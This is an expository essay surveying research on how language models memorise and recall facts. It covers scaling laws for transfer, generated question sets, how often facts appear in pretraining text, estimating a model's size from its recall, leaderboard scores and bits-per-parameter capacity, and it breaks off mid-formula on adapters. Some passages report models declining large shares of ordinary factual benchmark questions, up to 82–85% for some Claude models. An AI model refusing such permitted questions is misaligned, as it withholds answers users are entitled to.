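Pretraining on more text helps with some material much more than with other material. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to separate the part of the loss that further pretraining can remove from the part that it cannot. He fine-tuned 15 saved versions of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. He fitted the loss with

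L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E,

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves G, the transfer gap, unchanged. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect. E is the loss that remains with unlimited fine-tuning data.

The gap was largest, at 2.57, for biographies of invented people in a fantasy world. It was 1.31 for a statistics textbook, 0.60 for company emails, 0.55 for a cat's genome and 0.17 for new mathematics papers. For the biographies, the first term had fallen to about 0.05 by the end of pretraining, so unlimited further pretraining could shrink the bracket by only 2%. Halving the bracket's contribution by fine-tuning would take about 280 times as much biography text, since 2^(1/0.123) ≈ 280.

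We would expect this if the biographies' names and events were mostly arbitrary, because a model couldn't learn them from any amount of text about the real world. But G reflects more than missing facts. The emails were part of Pythia's pretraining data, yet their gap was larger than that of the mathematics papers, which were too new to have been included. Barnett thinks the genome's gap is small because the sequence has little structure to learn.

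The estimates also come from small experiments, which used at most 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data and included no randomly initialised network. Liew and Kato tried the same formula on their runs and found that their own formula fitted better in every setting, so the values of G are only a rough guide.

### Why facts are different

Python has rules that apply across programs, so training on one file helps a network predict another. Pretraining can reduce the data needed for such a task without supplying any facts. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) pretrained a network on the output of random computations, then trained it on real data. The network reached a similar final loss with about a million fewer real examples than one trained from a random start, though its pretraining used some 20 million synthetic examples.

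A person's birthplace, by contrast, follows no rule that a network could learn from other people's birthplaces. Let c be the share of test questions whose facts appear in the question-answer pairs, m the chance that the network recalls such a fact, and g the chance that it guesses a fact it has not seen. Its expected score is then

c × m + (1 − c) × g.

More questions about other people may raise m and g by helping the network recognise reworded questions and guess better, but they cannot raise c.

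Measuring the gain as extra training data can be misleading on TriviaQA, because about 33.6% of its test questions repeat a training question. If a randomly initialised network recalled 80% of those answers and guessed 1% of the rest correctly, it would score 27.5%, slightly more than the 26.25% that Huber and colleagues measured for pretrained T5-base. By this measure, pretraining would be worth no extra data, even though the network would have learned no facts beyond those in its training pairs. On the questions that repeat nothing, the same network would score 1%. Training it on more questions about unrelated facts would barely raise that score, however many were added, so the effective data transferred would have no finite value.

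### 65 million generated questions

Extra question-answer pairs could replace pretraining only if they covered the facts in the test. The nearest experiment is *PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, about 740 times as many as its 88,000 human-written pairs from Natural Questions.

They first trained a model to pick out the 10 million Wikipedia passages that people were most likely to ask about. Other models chose possible answers in each passage and wrote 279 million questions to match. A question-answering system with access to Wikipedia then tried to answer each question without any indication of which passage it came from. The researchers kept a question-answer pair only if the system gave the same answer, which left 23% of the questions. The remaining pairs contain about 90% of the answers to the development questions in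 Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In a check of 50 questions, 82% accurately reflected their passage.

Lewis, Wu and colleagues then trained the pretrained BART-large on these pairs together with the usual training questions. The model learned slowly, taking 70 passes through the data. After final fine-tuning on the usual questions alone, it scored 32.7% on Natural Questions, up from 26.5%, and 33.2% on TriviaQA, up from 26.7%.

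The Natural Questions scores show where the improvement came from. RePAQ, in the last row, looks up similar questions among the same pairs and copies the answer of the best match.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer in training set | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, usual training questions | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| BART-large, with PAQ | 28.2% | 52.8% | 24.4% | 9.4% |
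| BART-large, with PAQ, then final fine-tuning | 32.7% | 69.8% | 22.2% | 7.5% |
| RePAQ | 47.3% | 73.5% | 39.7% | 26.0% |

"New" here means absent from the original training set. Many of these questions are not new to a model trained on PAQ, which contains 9% of the test questions word for word and paraphrases of many others. The extra pairs helped most on questions whose facts the original training set lacked. Before the final fine-tuning, BART scored about as well on both kinds of new question as T5-11B, which scored 22.2% and 9.4% with about 27 times as many parameters. Question-answer pairs that contain the right facts can make up for a pretrained model's much smaller size, at least on this test.

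Adding pairs does not help if their answers are unreliable. The lookup system scored 27.9% on the development questions with only the 88,000 human-written pairs, but 21.6% with 58 million generated questions that had not been through the final filter. A filtered set of 14 million raised the score to 38.6%, and the full 65 million raised it to 41.6%.

BART still scores almost 15 points below RePAQ, so it failed to produce many answers that were in its training data. Lewis, Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger network might memorise more of the pairs.

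They started from BART's pretrained weights, however, so their results do not show how many pairs a model starting from random weights would need. KGT5, trained from random weights on a knowledge graph, overtook pretrained T5-small, which suggests that such a model could also do well with PAQ. But it would have to learn both English and the facts from the generated questions, and even BART needed 70 passes to learn the pairs.

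## Model size, rare facts and the scores of recent models

Larger networks do answer more questions from memory. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, without salient span masking, and got these exact-match scores:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 23.8% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| 770 million | 28.7% | 30.6% | 28.5% |
| 3 billion | 35.1% | 33.6% | 30.4% |
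| 11 billion | 42.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% |

The largest network has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. On average, a tenfold increase in size adds about 11 points on TriviaQA, but only 5.5 on WebQuestions and 4 on Natural Questions.

Test questions that repeat training questions limit the gain from a larger model, because even a fairly small model gets most of them right. On the repeated questions in Natural Questions, T5-11B beat the much smaller BART-large by only about 10 points, which adds three points to its lead on the whole test. But TriviaQA repeats about as many questions, so repetition doesn't explain why its scores rise so much faster with model size.

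The marking explains some of the difference. Natural Questions accepts far fewer versions of each answer than TriviaQA, so a larger model's extra correct answers are more likely to be marked wrong. When Roberts and colleagues checked answers by hand, their best model's score rose from 36.6 to 57.8. If exact match understates the scores of all model sizes by the same ratio, the real gain on Natural Questions is about 10.6 points instead of 6.7, still well below the 18.5 points on TriviaQA. The rest of the difference may arise because TriviaQA's quiz questions often contain several clues, so a model that has stored more facts has more chances to recognise one.

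### How often the pretraining text mentions a fact

Recall also depends on how often a fact appears in a model's pretraining text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text to find the people, places and things in each document. For each test question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

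They then tested two families of models with public pretraining text, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They put four example questions with answers before each test question and did not fine-tune the models. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of about ten points for each tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it scored over four times as high as a model with 560 million parameters.

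The number of relevant documents is only a rough measure of how often the pretraining text states a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Of ten relevant documents, therefore, only three or four may state the fact.

Two other results suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Human annotators who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did the GPT-Neo models when they were given a paragraph containing the answer.

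Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of relevant documents directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band and deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. A second model, trained on the remaining pages, did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models did about equally well on questions that had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong.

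This is good evidence that training on the documents causes the better recall. The true effect may be smaller, though, because the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and the deleted pages also held other information about the same people and places.

For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy in the BLOOM family rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a good system with access to documents. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the exact number means little. The estimate also assumes that the training stays the same, but BART-large's gains from 65 million generated questions show that different training can make up for a smaller size.

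### When the text does not contain the answer

Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions for which their program found no relevant documents, assuming it had missed them. Such questions are useful, however, for measuring how often a model can answer without having read the fact. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) looked for such questions by searching the pretraining text of nanochat, a family of small open models pretrained on 97 million educational web pages.

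For each question, Gu and colleagues retrieved the 100 best-matching pages and searched them for the reference answer. Another language model then judged whether the text around each match answered the question. They called a question "supported" if at least one page passed this check. In Natural Questions, 66.2% of the questions were supported, and in SQuAD, 70.9% were.

The nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the supported questions in Natural Questions and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, it scored 11.4% and 1.5%. The same model answered both groups, so its command of English can't explain the gap. The 0.8% also suggests that guessing adds very little to the Natural Questions score. Some unsupported questions are faulty, though, such as one asking who won "last year's" college basketball title, and more training text wouldn't help the model answer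 those.

For the two larger model sizes, accuracy on supported questions was more than twice as high when a question had more than 50 supporting pages as when it had one to five. This was not true for the smallest size. The table gives the range of scores on supported questions across two or three versions of each size.

| Parameters | Natural Questions, closed-book | Natural Questions, passage supplied | SQuAD, closed-book | SQuAD, original passage supplied |
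|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3–0.4% | 2.1–2.8% | 0.3–0.5% | 4.2–8.6% |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8% | 46.8–51.6% | 11.4–12.2% | 67.2–68.6% |
| 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0% | 47.9–50.3% | 14.1–16.7% | 67.0–72.1% |

The smallest model failed almost completely even when it was given the answer, so its main problem seems to be answering questions at all. Gu and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorise the facts, but T5-base, with less than half as many parameters, scored 25.9% on Natural Questions after fine-tuning. The jump from 0.4% to 20% is therefore poor evidence about how storage grows with model size.

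### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is the most extensive recent test of size and recall. Li designed it to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it. A parameter can store only a few bits of information, so a model that recalls more facts should need more parameters. Better training can help a small model reason well, but it can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened. Li calls such facts incompressible.

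The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401, most of them easy. Another 557 come from Wikidata and ask, for example, when a bridge opened or a journal was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other sources.

Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, from common facts to very obscure ones. For example, a question belongs in tier 3 if the third landmark gets it right and the second gets it wrong. Tier 7 contains questions that all six landmarks missed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Li later removed 89 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong.

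A model's score, A, is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242.

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and the constant 0.242 is worked out from Li's published size estimates. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, so the line gives 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 54% for one with 70 billion. The fit has an R² of 0.910, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

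To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the formula backwards:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

Small differences in score therefore produce large differences in estimated size. An error of 8 percentage points changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(0.08/0.159), or about 3.2. Li's 90% prediction band extends by the same factor in each direction. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters and a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

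Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The largest error was for a 70-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, which the formula estimated at about 490 billion.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a selection step sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters the model uses for a given token are called its active parameters, and can be a small fraction of the total.

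Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. This makes sense if facts are spread across the experts. The weights that help a model name Dante's birthplace may be inactive while it processes a sentence about football, but they still store the fact for when a question about Dante comes up. Leaving some experts inactive therefore saves computation on each token without reducing how much the model can store.

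### Size and release date

On many tests, newer models match much larger older ones. According to the densing law, models' ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li tested whether this applies to facts by adding release dates to the formula for 100 open models that came out between September 2023 and June 2026.

If the law held for facts, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may be zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month.

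The result rules out rapid improvement in storing facts, but not slow improvement. At the top of the range, scores would rise by about four points a year, the same gain as from making a model 1.8 times larger. Newer models may also refuse more questions, which would hide some improvement.

### How much the landmarks determine

Li's choice of questions partly guarantees the result. The tiers are defined so that the first landmark gets all of tier 1 right and misses everything above it, so it should score one-seventh, or 14%. The second should score two-sevenths, and so on. For the five landmarks of known size, the table compares these expected scores with the fitted line.

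| Landmark | Parameters | Score implied by the tiers | Score on Li's fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 72% |

The tiers alone imply a rise of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 that Li measured. So the slope mostly reflects which landmarks Li chose, and a different set could have made it steeper or shallower. Li also left the landmarks out of the fit one at a time, but this doesn't remove their influence, because they had already determined which questions are in the test.

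The more informative finding is that other companies' models fall near the same line, which the tiers do not guarantee. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed by OpenAI rather than Li, also provides some support. Model size accounted for 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores, though only ten models had suitable results.

### Refusals and flawed questions

Li's scoring counts a refusal as ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost so many facts, so its lower score probably reflects its refusals more than its knowledge. Li therefore treats the size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

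Li, the only author, is chief scientist at Pine AI, a start-up that makes AI assistants. An AI coding agent did much of the work, and the first version appeared after about four days, without outside review. That version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. The first version subtracted marks for wrong answers, and Li's paper said that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code changed negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot, which made large models look larger. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these named a researcher who shares a name with someone else.

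Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan do not put much trust in that figure either, and think it shows how much the method depends on scoring choices. Li agreed in a reply and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different choices. The revised paper, whose results are described above, drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives bands for its estimates.

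The lack of a strong time trend held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan repeated that analysis with adjustments for company and model family, without the landmarks, and with both ways of scoring the tiers. In every case the change was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction.

The estimates are least certain for the largest models, because very few open models in the fit have a trillion parameters or more. Moonshot AI has since introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. Testing Kimi K3 would be a useful check on Li's line, which predicts a score of about 79% for a model of that size.

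### Names are easier than dates

Li's results also add to the evidence on frequency. Across 78 Wikidata questions, views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly.

But a subject's fame helps models more with names than with dates. For obscure subjects, with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding or opening year 26% of the time. For subjects with articles in 16 or more editions, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li's explanation is that many texts name a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the number of documents mentioning the subject and the answer together predicts recall better than the number mentioning the subject alone.

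### Scores of leading models

The most recent closed-book results come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Version 1.1, from October 2026, reports accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and a net score. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

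In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published on 17 November 2026, ranks two newer models above it for accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The order changes when wrong answers count against a model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. It gave no full answer to the other 37%. If it had guessed on those and got a quarter of them right, it would have matched Fable 5.1's accuracy without storing any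 more facts.

On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model also gave more wrong answers and had the same net score as the older one. It may have stored more facts, or it may only have attempted more questions.

Some scores also combine two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Claude Fable 5 handed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to Claude Opus 4.8. The entries for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also allow such handovers, so their scores may not come from a single set of weights.

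Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Those scores are not directly comparable with scores on version 1.1, but that version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

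Google's FACTS benchmark includes a test without search, known as the parametric test, and one with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models from 2025:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro led Claude 4.5 Opus by 46 points without search, but by only 11 with search. This could be because the models store different amounts of knowledge or because they differ in how readily they refuse to answer.

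Results from SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, suggest that refusals can have a very large effect on scores. According to *SimpleQA Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no extra instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average before the change, and declined under 1% after it. The new scores are fairer to cautious models, but they include more lucky guesses.

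### Why a score is not the share of facts known

Scores on these tests depend on how the tests' makers chose the questions, and they often choose ones that models get wrong. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that a model stores 68% of all facts. The SimpleQA questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering removed some that were easy for newer models. AA-Omniscience mostly covers professional subjects and no longer includes its easiest questions.

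Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions and build a test from the 200 that an existing model gets wrong. A newer model that correctly answers 50 of those 200, plus the other 800, will score 25% on the test, even though it answers 85% of the original questions correctly.

The choice of test questions can also make a model seem to know more than it does. Kandpal and colleagues found that many TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in GPT-Neo's pretraining text. Quiz writers tend to choose things people have heard of, so a high TriviaQA score gives little indication of how many facts a model has retained from only one or two mentions in its pretraining text.

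## How many bits a parameter can hold

Researchers measure how much a model can store in total by training it from random weights on randomly generated data with a known information content. This way, the measurement doesn't depend on a choice of test questions. The model has read nothing else, so it can't work out the random data from general knowledge. If it reproduces the data better than chance, it must have stored them in its weights.

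A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a random birth month carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A model's bits per parameter is the number of bits it has stored divided by its number of parameters. Li's method of estimating a model's size from its factual recall depends on this ratio having a limit.

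### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program picked each person's details at random from fixed lists.

| Detail | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.0 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
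| Total (before rounding) | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this follows from the employer and adds no information. For each detail, the program chose one of 50 sentence templates, and then put the sentences in random order. A model could therefore be trained on 1,000 biographies of the same person with no two identical.

To find out how much a model had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li converted its loss into bits. Suppose the model gives a person's true employer a probability q. It then lacks −log₂ q of the 8.0 bits. A model that has learned nothing gives each employer a probability of 1/263 and lacks all 8.0 bits. If it gives the right one a probability of 0.5, it lacks one bit and has stored the other seven. For a model with P parameters and a dataset of N people, the full formula is

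bits per parameter = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P.

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, about 2^47.6. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses per person on the names and on the details, in natural logarithms. The calculation leaves out the loss on all other words, because predicting a stock phrase takes no knowledge of the person.

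Names add information because the model has to learn which ones occur. A perfect model gives each of the N names a probability of 1/N, so p₁ = ln N and each name contributes log₂(N₀/N) bits. With 10 million people, that is 4 bits. Each person then contributes 51.6 bits and the whole dataset contains about 516 million bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 258 million parameters to learn it.

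Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, a model's weights must contain at least as many bits as the top line of the formula. This minimum holds on average over random datasets, but not for a single fixed dataset. A programmer could build that dataset into the network's design, leaving nothing for the parameters to store.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A model's depth and width made little difference, provided it had at least two layers. Models learned almost everything when the dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The best models still stored at least 2 bits per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the number of details per person, the length of those details and the variety of possible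 values.

The models could also use most of this knowledge to answer questions. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half almost as well as they completed the original biographies. Only models at the limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2. The models could do this only because each person's biography appeared in varied wording. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored only slightly fewer bits, but even after fine-tuning they could use almost none of them to answer questions.

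### What lowers the figure

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the training conditions one at a time. The table's figures for experts and unrelated text are the 2 bits or 1 bit from ordinary training, divided by the reduction they measured.

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
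| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts | 1.5 |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| 100 exposures, 32 experts | 0.7 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths unrelated text | 0.05 |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | 0.5 |

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web collection can expose a model to a famous fact thousands of times. With 100 exposures, a model's design also begins to affect how much it stores. GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral models, because they use a type of layer that is harder to train.

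Quantisation, which here means rounding the weights after training, shows how densely they store knowledge. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so a model that stores 2 bits of knowledge per weight reaches a quarter of the maximum. Rounding to 4 bits loses some of the knowledge, which may be partly due to the rounding method. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training with 4-bit weights from the start might avoid some of this loss.

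The mixture-of-experts model used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower after 1,000 exposures. This fits Li's finding that total size predicts a model's factual recall better than active size does.

Unrelated text reduced storage capacity the most. In this experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were descriptions drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. The model could learn almost nothing about them, but this text cut its capacity for the useful biographies by a factor of 20. Longer training helped a lot, and with 1,000 exposures the model stored about 0.8 bits per parameter despite the unrelated text. Text that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

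Adding a marker to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model wasn't told what the marker meant, so it must have learned that the text after it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the source website's name in front of ordinary training text for the same reason.

### A 7-billion-parameter model and Wikipedia

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. That is enough for about 290 million biographies at 47.6 bits each, not counting the names. The study's lists contain only 160 million names, so this number just illustrates the scale.

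Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They count at most 20.5 billion words in total, 4.5 billion in Wikipedia and up to 16 billion in the textbooks. Their estimate therefore assumes less than 0.68 bits of knowledge per word, which they say they believe but did not measure.

The paper's sample biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or 0.88 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia would contain about 4 billion bits and easily fit in the model, but Wikipedia and the textbooks together would contain 18 billion, which is too many. Real text probably has fewer new facts per word than these biographies, because it also explains things and repeats facts found elsewhere. So the claim is plausible for Wikipedia but less certain for the textbooks. To reach the capacity the claim assumes, a model would also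 have to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times.

### Memorisation as code length saved

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity through compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to encode a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives the text. Texts that the model predicts better therefore have shorter codes.

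A short code doesn't prove that the model memorised the text. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the answer to a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore split what a model learns from its data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular examples:

unintended memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

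generalisation = I(X; Θ̂) − unintended memorisation.

X is the data, Θ is the true process that generated it, and Θ̂ is the trained model. H is the uncertainty about X that remains once everything after the bar is known, and I(X; Θ̂) is all the information the model contains about X.

In practice, a reference model stands in for the true process. For each text, the estimate is

memorised bits = max(0, log₂ [p_model(x) / p_reference(x)]).

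If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 45, the trained model has memorised 15 bits of it. If the trained model needs 70, it has memorised none.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues removed generalisation altogether by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helped to predict another. They trained each model on datasets of different sizes and took the largest amount it memorised:

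capacity = max over N of [N × S × log₂ V − Σ −log₂ p_model(xᵢ)],

where N is the number of strings, S is their length and V is the size of the vocabulary. Small models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off.

Across 16 designs with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when the models trained with 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers (float32). Doubling the bits in each weight raised capacity by only 9%. The individual 16-bit results ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. The largest model stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to nearly 36,000 strings. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

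Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to predict new text better. With enough training text, they completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. Models at capacity had apparently replaced details of individual passages with patterns that applied to many.

### Why the two figures differ

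Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made through quantisation, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and used quantisation only as a further test. The two studies differ mainly in what the models stored and what the researchers counted.

A model trained on biographies has to link each name to six details, however the sentences are worded or ordered. It also uses some of its capacity on the sentences themselves, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that capacity. A model trained on random strings only has to continue each string, and the count includes every bit it saves.

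The models trained on strings also had far more exposures to their data. They trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a dataset of 36,000 would have appeared about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies.

Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with up to 40,000 exposures and a careful search for the best training settings. They looked for the smallest network that could learn every triple in each dataset. For the six largest datasets, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also counted partly memorised strings, rather than requiring perfect learning, which may explain some of the remaining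 difference. None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so it is not clear how much each contributes.

Basareh and colleagues emphasise a different result, which seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter. The width d that a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

They conclude that language models may be able to store substantially more than earlier studies suggested. But this formula leaves out the growth of the table that holds one vector for each entity. With 49,920 facts, the table had about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total, while the rest of the network had only 4,617. Counting all of them brings the result back to about 2 bits per parameter.

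Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, making the table much smaller. The width the network needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the parameters, the two networks stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so storage per parameter hardly depended on whether the parameters were in the table or the layers.

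Other set-ups give lower numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a 2026 study of memorisation and generalisation, measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels, though it did not look for the point in training when storage peaked. Across these studies, the finding that storage grows in proportion to model size has held up better than any particular number of bits per parameter.

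### Looped models and adapters

Some recent models pass each token through the same layers several times, which gives them more computation without more parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested whether this also lets a model store more. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, running the layers either once or four times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases.

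Looping did help the models combine what they had stored. On the hardest version of a nested arithmetic test, a three-layer model scored 11.0% with one pass and 92.2% with four. *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reusing layers improved reasoning but left storage almost unchanged. Its evidence on storage is weaker because it measured a model's confidence in its predictions rather than their accuracy. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) similarly found that looping improved mathematics scores on ordinary benchmarks but did little for scores on common-sense questions, which improved with extra memory parameters.

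An adapter is a small set of new parameters that changes the behaviour of a finished model. In the most common kind, LoRA, the original weights W stay fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B:

new weights = W + (a/r) × BA,

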